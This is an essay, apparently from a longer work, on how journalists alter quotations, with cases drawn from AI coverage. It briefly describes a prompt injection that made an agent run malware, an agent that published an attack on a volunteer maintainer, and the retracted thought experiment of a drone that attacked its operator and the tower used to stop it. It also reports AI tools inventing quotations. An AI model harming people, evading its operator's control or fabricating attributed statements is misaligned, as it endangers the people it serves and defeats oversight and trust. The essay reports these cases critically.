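Many newsrooms officially allow almost no changes to quotations. The Associated Press' *Statement of News Values and Principles* (2024) states, "Quotations must be accurate and precise." The 2009 edition of the agency's stylebook, which Haapanen cites, told reporters never to alter a quotation, "even to correct minor grammatical errors or word usage". They could replace a small slip of the tongue with an ellipsis, but only with extreme caution. The Canadian Journalism Foundation's *Cleaning quotes* adds that reporters who doubted a quotation were to drop it or ask the speaker to clarify.

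Other authorities are less strict. In its rulings since 2000, Finland's Council for Mass Media has let journalists edit the language of a quotation, merge several remarks into one and move the result to a different scene, as long as the meaning stays the same. Whether an edit is acceptable therefore depends largely on who decides what the original remarks meant.

American editors grew stricter about quotations when recording became common. When the Los Angeles Times informally surveyed major newspapers for *Wide Respect for Sanctity of the Spoken Word* in 1989, most editors said they would rather paraphrase an ungrammatical remark than correct it. Reporters who covered Congress in the 1950s remembered members explaining a vote and trusting the reporter to write the statement. Sportswriters also improved their subjects' remarks. The baseball manager Leo Durocher supposedly said, "Nice guys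 finish last." According to the sportswriter Leonard Koppett, he had pointed at a rival manager and said, "He's a nice guy, and he's in last place." Durocher happily adopted the improved version.

Journalists interviewed for *Are Quotes Sacred?* (Germer, 1995) still disagreed about altering quotations. "You can't fix quotes. Period," said Susan Feeney of the *Dallas Morning News*. David Hayes, a Toronto magazine writer, said he had compressed quotations for most of his career, for instance by joining two sentences spoken in a car to three spoken in an office. Matthew Wald of the *New York Times* thought most people would look inarticulate if reporters relied on transcripts. The sportswriter Linda Robertson noticed that reporters tidied the grammar of people they liked but quoted exactly when they wanted to "nail somebody".

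### How often the words are wrong

Adrienne Lehrer, a linguist at the University of Arizona, checked printed quotations against tapes. In national publications' reports on the 1984 presidential debates, 60 percent of the quotations were verbatim, according to Deseret News. For Arizona newspaper reporters and writers for university publications, the figure was only 10 percent. The Spanish researcher Doris Johnson Barella later found that about one in five quotations from press conferences and speeches was verbatim, according to Haapanen.

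These figures measure changes in wording, so a quotation with one wrong word counts as an error. Lehrer thought most of the errors were trivial, and she rarely found a quotation incompatible with what the speaker had intended. She blamed memory rather than dishonesty. People can remember the exact words of about one clause at a time. They then keep its meaning but forget its wording to make room for the next. If a reporter without a recorder writes down one clause while hearing another, they will reconstruct much of what the speaker said.

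Reconstruction can still introduce a different idea. In Lehrer's material, one speaker said "greenery" and the newspaper printed "landscaping", which hardly matters, but another said "Spanish" and the writer wrote "Mexican". Near-synonyms are even riskier in technical subjects. A reporter could easily remember "the agent attempted to delete the files" as "the agent tried to destroy the files", which suggests malice.

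The debates were probably an easy test, because millions of people had watched them and anyone could check the tape. Most quotations about AI come from phone calls, emails and statements. Reporters can copy emails and statements exactly, but outsiders can rarely check a quotation from a call.

A small change to a quotation does the most damage when other outlets repeat it. In the 1980s, Colorado governor Richard Lamm spoke about expensive end-of-life medical care. "We've got a duty to die and get out of the way," he said, "with all of our machines and artificial hearts", so that the next generation could build a reasonable life. A *Denver Post* reporter couldn't quite hear one word and guessed at it. An editor then removed an ellipsis. The published version read, "You got a duty to die and get out of the way."

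Lamm had included himself among those with the duty and had been talking about machines that prolong life, but the printed sentence seemed to order other people to die. The Associated Press picked it up, the New York *Daily News* announced that the governor had told the aged to "drop dead", and the *Boston Globe* ran a cartoon of him kicking old people off a cliff. The Associated Press's ban on altering quotations did not prevent the error, because the quotation had already been altered when its journalists saw it. Germer found the misquotation still resurfacing more than a decade later.

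### The American legal test

U.S. law tolerates a good deal of rewording in quotations. The leading case is the Supreme Court's *Masson v. New Yorker Magazine, Inc., et al* (1991). *Masson Ruling Sets Up Jury As Editor* (Denniston, 1991) described it as the Court's first ruling on the legal risks of fabricating quotations. Jeffrey Masson, a psychoanalyst who had lost his post at the Sigmund Freud Archives, sued over six passages in Janet Malcolm's profile of him. None appeared in the same form in more than 40 hours of taped interviews, though Malcolm said that some came from conversations she had not taped.

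In the best-known passage, Malcolm quoted Masson as saying that senior analysts had treated him "like an intellectual gigolo". On tape, he said they saw him as "a private asset but a public liability". Another passage concerned a remark about the sterility of psychoanalysis that Masson had added to a lecture. Malcolm quoted him as saying, "I don't know why I put it in." On tape, he told her why: "I really do believe psychoanalysis is entirely sterile."

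The appeals court had excused the changes as rational interpretations of what Masson had said. The Supreme Court rejected that reasoning because readers take quotation marks to mean that the writer is reporting the speaker's words, not interpreting them. But the Court also refused to treat every deliberate change beyond correcting grammar as a falsehood. The justices recognised that writers who put speech into print must add punctuation and make rambling comments intelligible. Haapanen's recordings later showed much the same thing.

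A public figure who sues for libel must show that the writer published a defamatory falsehood knowingly or recklessly. The Court held that deliberately altering a quotation does not meet that standard unless the alteration materially changes the statement's meaning. The justices found that five of the six passages differed enough for a jury to consider them. Masson lost in November 1994, after a second trial. The jury found that two of the five quotations were false, but that Malcolm had not recklessly falsified one of them and that the other was not defamatory.

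*Jonah Lehrer, Bob Dylan, and journalistic unquotations*, a post on the linguists' blog Language Log, pointed out the odd contrast between Malcolm, who kept her place at the *New Yorker*, and Jonah Lehrer, another of its writers, who resigned in 2012 after inventing Bob Dylan quotations that seemed less consequential. A reader replied that Lehrer had also lied to cover up the inventions.

The material-change test protects a speaker's reputation but doesn't protect readers from being misled. If an engineer warns that an agent with full access could delete files, and a newspaper drops the condition about access, the meaning has changed. But the engineer looks no worse for it and would probably have no legal case, and neither would readers who were misled about the danger. For most quotations about AI, newsrooms therefore have to prevent distortion themselves.

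### Checking a quotation with its source

Simon Willison, the software developer who wrote about the launch of Operator, keeps a record of his press appearances that shows such interviews from the interviewee's side. In July 2025, Matt O'Brien of the Associated Press emailed him about Grok, the chatbot from Elon Musk's company xAI, which had been searching for Musk's opinions before answering controversial questions. Willison (2026) noted in *23 posts tagged “press-quotes”* that they spoke that day for eight and a half minutes. The excerpts he reproduced contain a little over 90 of his words, which would take less than a minute to say aloud.

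The article quoted Willison calling Grok 4 "a very strong model", and also reported that he needed transparency before he would build software on it. It kept his clumsy phrase "a sort of pointed question that is around controversial topics", which a reporter tidying Willison's speech would probably have cut. That suggests O'Brien followed his agency's rule, although nobody can be sure without a recording.

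In February 2026, Cade Metz of the *New York Times* took the extra step of emailing Willison some bullet points to check after interviewing him for an article about Moltbook, a social network for AI agents. One described Willison as "intrigued" to see the bots prompting one another to sound like the robots of old science fiction. Willison replied that this wasn't accurate, because he had seen similar behaviour before, and suggested "entertained", which the newspaper used.

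Readers could have drawn quite different conclusions from "intrigued" and "entertained." Some observers thought the bots' chatter showed machines conspiring against their makers. An expert who was "intrigued" might seem to take that possibility seriously, while one who was "entertained" plainly didn't. The disputed word was the reporter's own, used in a paraphrase to describe Willison's state of mind, so checking only the direct quotations would have missed it.

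Newsrooms nevertheless have good reasons not to give sources control over what they print. The Associated Press does not let interviewees approve its text before publication, and it does not give them a full list of questions in advance. A source who could approve the text could correct mistakes, but could also withdraw an honest admission. This danger is greater in AI coverage because many sources work for the companies being covered and have press officers who can dispute the wording.

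Even a call to clarify a remark can go wrong. Gene Miller of the *Miami Herald* told Germer that when a quotation was garbled, he called the source and asked whether another version would sound better. He also said, "If you talk to somebody long enough, they'll say anything." Ralph Langer, executive editor of the *Dallas Morning News*, objected that "we aren't speechwriters for people". A quotation that a reporter composes and a source accepts is similar to the engineer's "It was hard to accept", except that the source had a chance to refuse it.

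Metz's method avoids most of these problems. He sent factual points rather than the article, and he remained free to reject the correction. A reporter covering AI agents could also read back any technical claim and ask whether a condition was missing, without offering to remove an embarrassing remark the speaker really made. This takes time, and it works only if someone acts on the answers. The *New Yorker* had a fact-checker telephone Masson before it published Malcolm's profile. He later said that the errors had alarmed him and that he had asked to see his quotations, but that the checker never got back to him. She disputed his account.

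A source's approval is also weak evidence that a quotation is exact. People remember what they meant better than what they said, so they often accept an altered line and sometimes object to a correct one. Jon Franklin, a journalism professor and two-time Pulitzer Prize winner, told Germer, "I have never been accused of changing a quote I actually changed." Hayes, who compressed quotations throughout his career, reported only one or two complaints.

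That helps to explain an apparent contradiction in a 2008 survey of biomedical researchers in five countries by Hans Peter Peters and colleagues. About 90 percent were concerned about being misquoted, yet most were content with the coverage they had personally received. Journalists may have treated them better than they expected, or they may have judged the articles by whether the meaning was right. Either way, their satisfaction does not show that the quotations were verbatim. The survey does suggest that fear of misquotation is more widespread than bad experiences. That fear may keep some experts from talking to reporters at all. The survey long predates AI agents, and scientists in a field with larger commercial and political stakes may answer differently.

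### Quotations invented by AI tools

Even when the journalists in Haapanen's study reworded quotations freely, they had heard the people they quoted. A language model has no such memory of a conversation and generates text that is likely to follow from its input. If a reporter asks it to extract quotations from a document, it may therefore return sentences that suit the speaker's views but are not in the document. These invented quotations can look more convincing than genuine ones because they are fluent and fit the article's argument.

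In February 2026, the technology site Ars Technica retracted a story about an AI agent that had published an attack on a volunteer software maintainer. The story contained AI-generated quotations that the maintainer had never said or written. The following month, the European newspaper group Mediahuis suspended a senior journalist whose newsletter had attributed invented statements to real people. He had used AI tools to summarise reports and trusted the results.

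The invented sentences would have broken the Associated Press rules even if they had matched the speakers' opinions perfectly. They also differ from most of the misquotations that Lehrer found. A reporter who misremembers a clause usually keeps its meaning, but an invented sentence may attribute to the speaker a view he has never considered. In coverage of AI risk, that view could be a warning or a reassurance that no expert gave.

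A reporter quoting a written source can search the original for the exact words before putting quotation marks around them. For a telephone interview, the reporter has to listen to a recording, because transcription software can make up words.

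## How tone of voice is lost in print

In January 2025, the *Washington Post* published an article by Gerrit De Vynck about the agents that AI companies were preparing to launch. The *Indianapolis Business Journal* reprinted it as *AI's next leap requires intimate access to your digital life*. De Vynck described a Google agent that filled an online shopping cart with the ingredients for a recipe. He also described a security researcher who staged a prompt injection that made an agent running on Anthropic's software download and run malware. The article ended with two sentences from Simon Willison. Willison (2025) linked to the article on his blog on 6 January and wrote that he was not sure his "skeptical tone of voice" came across in writing.

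### The quotation, clause by clause

Willison began with a condition, "If you ignore the safety and security and privacy side of things", and followed it with praise, "this stuff is so exciting, the potential is amazing". De Vynck put "Willison said" after the praise and ended the article with Willison's doubt: "I just don't see how we get past these problems."

The condition on Willison's praise survives fairly well in print, because the grammar makes clear that he calls agents exciting only if one ignores three serious problems. But readers can't tell from print how he meant "ignore". A level voice would suggest that he was setting the problems aside for a moment, and a dry one that he was making fun of people who really do ignore them.

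The praise is the part of Willison's quotation that depends most on tone of voice. Readers can't tell from the printed words whether he sincerely thought the potential was amazing or was stressing the word "so" to imitate the industry's enthusiasts.

Willison's doubt is clear in print, but "I just don't see how" means only that he couldn't think of a solution, which is weaker than saying that none exists. A listener might have heard whether he was puzzled or had given up hope.

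Anyone who read the whole article had other clues. Just before the quotation, De Vynck reported Willison's prediction that people would want agents and pay for them, and his view that it was unclear how the existing problems would be fixed. Much earlier, Willison had called language models "inherently gullible" and asked how anyone could unleash them on the public "without enormous problems coming up". A reader who remembered that would have found it hard to see him as an enthusiast.

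A company selling agents could put only the middle of the quotation on its website: "This stuff is so exciting, the potential is amazing," says Simon Willison, who has tested many AI tools. Every quoted word would be his, and most visitors would probably take it as a recommendation. The cut would be easy because "Willison said" already separates the praise from the doubt. If a radio station broadcast him saying the same nine words, his tone might still convey some of his scepticism.

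Willison's remark records one speaker's worry and does not show that readers misread him. He mentioned nobody who had.

### Quotations as demonstrations

In *Quotations as demonstrations* (1990), the psychologists Herbert Clark and Richard Gerrig offered an explanation of why even an exact quotation leaves something out. They argued that people who quote are demonstrating what somebody said, much as they might demonstrate a friend's limp by dragging one foot. Onlookers then see the limp for themselves instead of hearing a description such as "he favours his left leg".

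Clark and Gerrig hold that demonstrations are "nonserious and selective", as the linguist Philippe De Brabanter summarizes their view. They are nonserious because a person who drags a foot to imitate a friend's limp is not really lame, just as someone who quotes the words "I quit" has not resigned. They are selective because the imitator copies the walk but not the friend's height or coat. A person who quotes also chooses what to reproduce, such as the wording, the accent, the anger or a wave of the hand.

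Blackwell and colleagues (2015) studied spoken quotations, including one of cows ("Mooo"), and found that speakers act out a good deal with the voice and body but need not repeat the original words exactly. Newspapers instead try to keep the words, with varying success, and drop the performance. If De Vynck had repeated Willison's line to a colleague, he could have copied the doubtful voice, but he had no way to print it. According to Stanford News' *'Depictions' play key role in human communication but they're often overlooked* (2016), Clark holds that talk would be flat and lifeless without what people depict with their hands, voice, face and body.

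Losing the tone of voice is worse when the speaker is being ironic. In a 1984 paper, Clark and Gerrig proposed that an ironic speaker pretends to be someone who would mean the words sincerely. If Willison's praise was ironic, then he was in effect quoting an imagined enthusiast when he said "so exciting", and his tone signaled this. The newspaper's quotation marks attribute the enthusiasm to Willison himself.

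According to *Quote … Unquote* (2006), a paper on quotation in arguments, writers often quote people to hold them to an opinion, so a quotation that has lost its irony can commit a speaker to the view he was mocking.

*Demonstrating vs. Depicting*, a reply to De Brabanter, points out that paintings and sculptures also depict things and that philosophers of art still argue about how they do it, so calling a quotation a depiction leaves much unexplained. This objection applies only to the account of depiction. The claim that quoting involves selection is much harder to dispute, since anyone can compare a recording with a transcript.

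### Sarcasm by email and by voice

In *Egocentrism over e-mail* (2005), Justin Kruger, Nicholas Epley and two colleagues measured how much of a speaker's attitude gets through without the voice. Of their five experiments, the one closest to press quotation compared email with recorded speech. The researchers gave thirty pairs of university students a list of statements to communicate, half of them sarcastic and half serious. Some students sent theirs by email and others recorded them as voice messages. The recipients judged which statements were sarcastic, and the senders predicted how often the recipients would be right.

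Senders expected recipients to be right about 78 percent of the time, whether they used voice or email. Recipients of the voice messages were right 73 percent of the time and recipients of the emails 56 percent, according to Vickers, who described the study for the American Management Association. Half the statements were sarcastic, so guessing at random would have averaged 50 percent, and the researchers concluded that the email group had done no better than chance. Email removed most of the evidence of sarcasm, but senders did not allow for the loss and overestimated recipients' accuracy by about 22 percentage points, compared with about 5 for voice messages.

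These figures don't apply directly to newspapers. The students' recipients judged short statements on their own, whereas De Vynck's readers had a whole article for context. But the recipients also knew some statements were sarcastic and were looking for them, which news readers seldom do. The experiment is probably a better guide to what happens when a quotation circulates alone, in a headline or a social media post. Sarcasm is also an extreme case because missing it reverses the meaning, whereas a reader who misses a milder doubt will only think the speaker was more confident than he was.

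### Why the people involved don't notice

Kruger and his colleagues blamed the senders' overconfidence on egocentrism, the difficulty of setting aside one's own point of view. Senders who intend a line as sarcastic "hear" it that way as they type, so they overestimate how much of the sarcasm the words convey.

Two further experiments tested this explanation. The Psychologist, the magazine of the British Psychological Society, reports that in one, participants who read a sarcastic message aloud in a neutral tone before sending it became better at judging how likely recipients were to miss the sarcasm. In the other, participants emailed a joke, and those who had first watched a clip of someone performing it were more likely to overestimate how funny recipients would find it.

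The joke experiment comes closest to a reporter's situation because the senders had heard someone else deliver the joke well and then passed on only the text. A reporter who has just finished a telephone interview also has the speaker's voice fresh in mind, so a quotation that looks flat to everyone else may still sound sceptical to the reporter, who must decide whether it needs explaining. An editor who didn't hear the call has only the words and may be better placed to notice the problem. The participants were students passing on jokes, so applying the result to journalists is an inference.

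Willison noticed, unlike the typical sender in these experiments. Reading his own words in someone else's article, after the conversation was over, may have helped.

Readers have to imagine the speaker's tone for themselves. In a related paper, Epley and Kruger reasoned that because email is more ambiguous than speech, people's expectations should influence their impressions more over email. If the same is true of quotations, readers who know the speaker have an advantage. Regular readers of Willison's blog know him as somebody who warns about agents. Later in 2025, for instance, he wrote that an agent with access to private data, exposure to untrusted content and a way to communicate externally could let an attacker steal the data. Those readers would probably imagine a doubtful voice, while somebody who assumes that software developers love new software might imagine a cheerful one.

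### How reporters put the tone back

People writing to friends can add a winking face to show that they are joking. Psychologists Thompson and Filik concluded in 2016 that emoticons may mark sarcasm more efficiently than ordinary language because they convey the intention more quickly, according to the Association for Psychological Science's *You're Joking*. Willison ended his remark about his lost tone with an exclamation mark. Newspapers don't normally add emoticons or exclamation marks to a speaker's words, so reporters have to convey the tone in the text around the quotation.

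The verb that introduces a quotation can suggest the attitude of the speaker or the reporter. De Vynck mostly used "said", which reveals little about the speaker's attitude. But in the text that IBJ reprinted, experts also "warn", executives "claim", and Yacine Jernite of Hugging Face, an online repository for AI software, "worries" that workers' data will help to replace them. "Claim" distances the reporter from a forecast, while "worries" attributes a feeling to Jernite that readers cannot check.

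The verb "acknowledged" treats a statement as true and suggests that the speaker was reluctant to make it. De Vynck wrote that industry leaders "have acknowledged" the risks of agents, and then quoted Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, saying that an agent could "take actions, spend money". Amodei had said this at a conference held by the US government's AI Safety Institute, where talking about risk was not much of an admission. De Vynck used the same verb for an interview with Helen King of Google DeepMind, who accepted that agents might raise privacy concerns. The article omits the reporter's question, a practice Haapanen calls monologisation, so readers can't tell whether King volunteered the point or conceded it under pressure.

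By choosing a different verb, a reporter could have added their own interpretation of Willison's tone to his closing line without changing the quotation. "Willison joked" would have made the praise sound ironic, "Willison conceded" would have made it sound like a reluctant compliment from a critic, and "Willison enthused" would have made him sound like a fan.

Reporters can also describe the speaker's manner, which the Associated Press stylebook encourages in some cases. Its advice, reproduced in Writing Explained's *AP Style Quotations in the News*, is that the manner of delivery is sometimes part of the context, and a smile or "a deprecatory gesture" may matter as much as the words. If Willison did laugh, "Willison said with a laugh" would have alerted readers to his tone, but left them to decide whether the laugh was ironic, nervous or friendly. "Willison said dryly" would have settled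 the question, but readers would have had to rely on the reporter's interpretation.

Even an accurate description of someone's behavior can mislead. The newsletter Capital Gains notes that reporters are free to mention that somebody scratched their nose or avoided eye contact. Such details can make an honest person look shifty. It also suggests that the convention of tidying quotations is an accident of history. If sound recording had come before writing, readers might expect every interview to be verbatim and full of such details, and today's quotations would seem stiff and rehearsed.

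Paraphrase is the most dependable way to keep a doubt that the speaker expressed only by voice, because the reporter can state it outright. De Vynck's sentence about the unresolved problems kept Willison's doubt but slightly changed his meaning. Saying it is unclear how the problems "will be fixed" implies that somebody will eventually fix them, whereas Willison's own words left open the possibility that nobody would. A quick check with the speaker can catch such shifts, as when Cade Metz emailed Willison about the word "intrigued".

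Reporters can avoid some of this interpretation by asking a follow-up question during the interview. If De Vynck had asked, "So should companies hold these products back?", Willison would have had to put his attitude into words, and the article could have quoted his answer. But the source may simply agree with the reporter's phrasing, as Haapanen's engineer did when asked whether her situation had been hard to accept. An open question, such as "How worried are you?", leaves more of the wording to the source.

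## How hedges and conditions drop out of quotations

If a speaker puts a doubt into words instead of leaving it to tone of voice, a reporter can print it. But an editor short of space cuts whatever seems to add least, and in an answer about risk that is often "I think", "in that test" or "if you've switched off the safeguards".

### What a cut can remove

A quotation can lose any of the four kinds of hedge: probability ("might"), condition ("if you've given it your password"), scope ("in a test", "for now") and confidence ("I suspect"). It can also lose the question the speaker was answering.

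Probability and confidence are easy to confuse. An engineer may be certain that a failure is rare, or suspect that it happens every time.

Pei and Jurgens (2021), in *Measuring Sentence-Level and Aspect-Level (Un)certainty in Science Communications*, drew up a similar list for scientific findings. It includes probability, condition, what they call framing (phrases like "we suspect"), the precision of numbers, the extent of an effect and suggestions about what people should do. It leaves out the question, since a scientific paper doesn't answer an interviewer.

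Trained readers then rated how certain about 1,500 findings sounded. The number of hedge words only partly accounted for the ratings, with a correlation of 0.55, where 1 would be a perfect match. A sentence calling for more research into whether one thing causes another plainly expresses doubt, but it may contain no hedge word. The readers marked fewer than 10 percent of conditions as uncertain, so an "if" clause evidently doesn't sound like doubt. An editor who keeps every "might" could still cut the "if" clause as a detail.

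### One answer, four versions

Suppose a reporter asks an engineer, "What's the worst thing this agent could do to an ordinary user?" The engineer replies, "I suspect it might send your private files to a stranger if you'd switched off the confirmation step. It did that once in our tests, with dummy files."

| Version | What the reader sees | The claim |
|---|---|---|
| Full answer | The question and the whole reply | Asked for the worst case, the engineer suspects that users who switch off a safeguard could suffer a leak, and has seen it once in testing |
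| Trimmed quotation | "It might send your private files to a stranger if you'd switched off the confirmation step," the engineer said. | Users who switch off a safeguard could suffer a leak |
| Partial quotation | The engineer warned that the agent "might send your private files to a stranger". | Any user could suffer a leak |
| Headline | New AI agent will "send your private files to a stranger", engineer warns | Users will suffer a leak |

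The trimmed quotation leaves out the question, the confidence and the scope, yet it would pass most newsroom checks. The condition goes next because it comes at the end of its sentence, where a cut doesn't show. "Might" is harder to remove because it is part of the verb. The headline writer has to open the quotation marks one word later and supply "will" outside them, which still leaves seven words inside the marks, all of them the engineer's.

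A company could instead trim the same answer to make it sound reassuring. "It did that once in our tests" sounds minor, but once in five tests would be far more alarming than once in five thousand. The engineer never gave the number of tests, so even someone who read the full answer would have to ask for it.

### The "rogue" drone of 2023

In this invented example, the speaker includes every hedge and other people remove them. In the best-known story of this kind about AI, the speaker seems to have left out the most important hedge.

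Colonel Tucker Hamilton, the US Air Force's chief of AI test and operations, spoke at a Royal Aeronautical Society conference on military aircraft and space technology, held in London on 23 and 24 May 2023. The society published a long summary of the event, Robinson and Bridgewater's *Highlights from the RAeS Future Combat Air & Space Capabilities Summit*, which covered just under 70 speakers. Willison (2023) copied the passage about Hamilton to his blog on 1 June.

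According to the summary, an AI-enabled drone in "one simulated test" searched for anti-aircraft missile sites, and a human operator decided whether it could attack. Because its training had rewarded it for destroying missiles, the drone treated the operator's refusals as an obstacle to its mission and attacked the operator. TheBlaze, an American conservative news site, quoted Hamilton on what happened next: "We trained the system: 'Hey don't kill the operator — that's bad.'" The drone then destroyed the communication tower that the operator used to stop it from attacking.

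The story vividly depicted a loss of control, which appealed to headline writers. The War Zone, a defence news site, compared it to the *Terminator* films, and the web address of its report includes "went full terminator in air force test".

There had been no test. Full Fact's *The US Air Force has denied that an AI-powered drone ‘attacked’ operators* recounts that on 2 June the society added a notice to its website saying that Hamilton admitted he "mis-spoke" and that the simulation was a hypothetical "thought experiment" from outside the military. "We've never run that experiment," he said, though he maintained that the outcome was plausible.

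The missing hedge concerned scope. Much of the coverage reported that the drone had attacked in a simulation, and so that nobody had died, but left out that the scenario was a thought experiment. A simulation shows what a particular piece of software did under particular conditions, and other engineers can ask to see that software, whereas a thought experiment shows only what somebody thinks software might do.

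The Air Force came close to blaming the press when its spokeswoman, Ann Stefanek, said that Hamilton's comments "were taken out of context and were meant to be anecdotal". Silicon UK's *US Air Force Denies Simulated AI Drone ‘Attacked’ Operator* reported this alongside Hamilton's own explanation, which was that he had used the wrong words. The two accounts are hard to reconcile. If reporters had removed the context, restoring it should have made the meaning clear, but "We trained the system" is a plain statement about the past, and Hamilton did not complain that anyone had misquoted it.

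Hamilton bears the largest share of responsibility. The society comes next, because its writers published an extraordinary claim by a senior officer, apparently without asking him when the test took place or what software it used. Business & Human Rights Resource Centre's *US colonel causes stir over potential challenges when using generative AI* (2023) reproduces a news report that traced the confusion to the circulation of the society's post. News sites that repeated the claim before checking it with the Air Force made the same mistake with a bigger audience. They can fairly say that they relied on a named official speaking about his own field, in the published record of a respectable institution, which reporters usually treat as a good source.

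Corrections followed quickly but unevenly. Willison added an update under the passage he had copied, and so did The War Zone, though its web address kept the original wording. The Daily Beast reported that Hamilton "mis-spoke" when he "outlined the creepy test results", which implies there were results. An Instagram video posted on the day of the society's notice claimed that a drone in training "had a mind of its own". Tuquero (2023) rebutted it three days later in *U.S. Air Force didn’t conduct AI simulation*, written for the fact-checking site PolitiFact.

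### Karpathy's "decade of agents"

Selective quotation can also make agents look weaker than the speaker meant. In October 2025 the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel published *Andrej Karpathy — AGI is still a decade away*, a conversation of almost two and a half hours with Karpathy, a co-founder of OpenAI who had also led AI work at Tesla. (AGI, or artificial general intelligence, roughly means AI that can do any intellectual work a person can.) Patel began by asking why Karpathy expected a decade of agents when others in the industry had predicted a year of agents. Karpathy was objecting to "over-prediction", but he also called some early agents "extremely impressive" and said that he used Claude and Codex daily.

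When Patel asked what would take ten years, Karpathy told him to picture an agent as "almost like an employee or an intern that you would hire", and to consider why he didn't already give his own employees' work to one. "The reason you don't do it today is because they just don't work," Karpathy said. Here "work" means doing a hired person's job. Quoted without the comparison, "they just don't work" means that agents are useless.

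The other much-quoted word, "slop," came about 35 minutes into the recording. Karpathy had just written a small imitation of ChatGPT, about 8,000 lines of code with an unusual design, and coding models had kept misunderstanding it. He complained that the industry "is trying to pretend like this is amazing, and it's not. It's slop." A few sentences later he said, "The models are amazing. They still need a lot of work." These remarks contradict each other unless "this" refers to something narrower than the models. The blogger thezvi, in *On Dwarkesh Patel's Podcast With Andrej Karpathy*, took "slop" to mean vibe coding, in which a person describes a program in plain language and lets the model write it. That is probably right, although Karpathy had led up to the word with a broader complaint, "Overall, the models are not there."

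News sites quoted different parts of this material. ITPro's *'It's slop'* used the harshest phrase as its headline and added "so your jobs are safe, at least for now". The article left out the comparison with an employee and all of Karpathy's praise. The Economic Times' *AGI is still a decade away, today's AI agents are slop* (2025) applied "slop" to agents in general.

Fortune ran two articles. Coacci (2025), in *As workers fear for AI job cuts*, reported under a headline that agents would take a decade "before they even work". She mentioned that Karpathy used Claude and Codex, but she printed "They just don't work" near the top and the comparison with an employee or intern several paragraphs later, as if it were advice on how to treat today's agents. In the interview, that comparison was the standard the agents failed to meet. Roytburg (2025), in *Did an OpenAI cofounder just pop the AI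 bubble?*, quoted "slop" in the fourth paragraph and "The models are amazing" much later, so readers who stopped early missed the praise. But she kept both the condition and the probability in Karpathy's security warning, that "if this isn't done well", bad code "might" pile up and lead to more breaches.

The Decoder's *AI researcher Andrej Karpathy says agentic AI is years away* gave a fuller account. It explained that Karpathy was comparing agents with interns and skilled employees, and it included his remark that a recent model was "surprisingly good compared to what existed a year ago". But it also used "They just don't work" as a subheading without this context.

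Karpathy soon clarified on X that his forecasts were five to ten times more pessimistic than what one would hear at an AI house party in San Francisco or read on Twitter, but "still quite optimistic" compared with those of "AI deniers and skeptics". Business Insider's *OpenAI cofounder Andrej Karpathy says it will take a decade* (2025) quoted both halves and said that he was not an AI sceptic. Roytburg reported only the pessimistic half and replaced the house parties with "many public predictions". This turned a joke about an excitable crowd into a disagreement with forecasters in general, although she balanced it with his comment that ten years should count as "a very bullish timeline for AGI".

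Part of the trouble was that people defined "agent" differently. Willison, who had declared 2025 the year of agents only a day before he heard the interview, noticed that Karpathy's definition differed from his own. Two people could therefore agree about what every product could do and still disagree about whether agents worked, and a headline has no room to explain why.

Dropping the "if" from a warning makes an agent look more dangerous, whereas dropping the comparison from Karpathy's criticism makes it look less capable. Readers who conclude that agents barely function may worry less about losing their jobs or about systems escaping control, but they may also become more reluctant to give an agent a credit card. No study seems to have measured which reaction these articles produced. Rob Miles, who makes videos about AI safety, was struck that people found the interview reassuring. As thezvi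 quotes him, he found it strange that the "anti hype" position was now "AGI is one decade away", which he still considered very alarming.

Karpathy also limited some of his claims to the present. He said that agents "currently" could not do an employee's work and that he preferred autocomplete, in which a model finishes a line the programmer has begun, "for now". In December, he noticed that agents were writing 80 percent of his code, when he had previously written 80 percent himself. Ma (2026), in *OpenAI cofounder says he hasn’t written a line of code in months*, reported in March that Karpathy had typed almost no code since. Writing code on instruction is only part of an employee's job, so he could still defend his forecast of a decade. But the headline version, which dropped "currently" and "for now" and said agents would not "even work" until about 2035, was out of date within two months.

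### How often news coverage overstates

Stories like these become famous because something went wrong. David Jurgens likewise complained that the examples of exaggeration in discussions of science news are "always these extreme cases", according to the University of Michigan School of Information's *UMSI researchers find journalists temper (un)certainty in science communications* (2022). He and Jiaxin Pei wanted to compare what scientists and journalists wrote about the same paper, using examples that nobody had picked for being bad.

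The researchers began with 128,942 pairings of an American news story with a scientific article, from 273 outlets. Software extracted the findings from both and matched sentences that shared enough words, which left 6,586 findings that appeared in both an abstract and the news. The researchers checked 70 matches by hand, and 63 referred to the same finding. A language model they had trained on human ratings then scored how certain each sentence sounded.

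On average, the journalists sounded less certain than the scientists, even after Pei and Jurgens controlled for field, journal, sentence length and reading difficulty. Journalists often rounded a precise number and put "roughly" in front of it. They were also cautious with recommendations, even when the scientists had been firm. But they tended to drop the scientists' expressions of their own doubt, such as "we suspect". Pei and Jurgens think reporters may do this to make the work seem more objective. If reporters treat speech the same way, "I suspect" is the part of the invented engineer's answer least likely to be printed.

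The model's scores agreed only moderately well with human ratings. Matching by shared words also tends to select news sentences that stay close to the original, so the method may have missed findings that journalists heavily reworded.

An earlier British study is less flattering, though it reflects better on journalists than one might expect. Sumner, Vivian-Griffiths and colleagues (2014), in *The association between exaggeration in health related science news*, collected 462 press releases about health research that 20 leading British universities issued in 2011, along with the scientific papers and 668 news stories. They looked for three kinds of exaggeration: firmer advice than the paper gave, a causal claim where the paper had found only a correlation, and a conclusion about humans drawn from research on animals, cells or simulations. Because they had the press releases, they could check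 whether the exaggeration was already there before journalists wrote their stories.

| Kind of exaggeration | Press releases containing it | News stories containing it, after an exaggerated release | News stories containing it, after an accurate release |
|---|---|---|---|
| Advice | 40% | 58% | 17% |
| Causal claim | 33% | 81% | 18% |
| Conclusion about humans | 36% | 86% | 10% |

The researchers expressed these gaps as odds ratios. For causal claims, the odds of an exaggerated story were 81 to 19 (about 4.3) when the press release was exaggerated and 18 to 82 (about 0.22) when it was accurate. Dividing the first by the second gives an odds ratio of roughly 20. The ratio was 6.5 for advice and 56 for conclusions about humans.

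These figures suggest that much of the exaggeration in the news came from universities, but they do not prove that the press releases caused it. An over-enthusiastic scientist might have told the press officer and the reporter the same thing. The universities also gained little extra coverage by exaggerating. About 57 percent of the releases with exaggerated causal claims led to at least one news story, compared with 50 percent of the others, a difference that could be due to chance. Releases that included a caveat about a causal claim did no worse, and possibly better, though very few included one.

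Press officers may have become more careful after the earlier study of health news attracted wide publicity. *Causal overstatements reduced in press releases following academic study of health news* reports that the share of sampled British releases that overstated a causal claim fell from 28 percent in 2014 to 13 percent in 2015, after the publicity. The drop could have had other causes, and the smaller fall in exaggerated news stories was not statistically significant.

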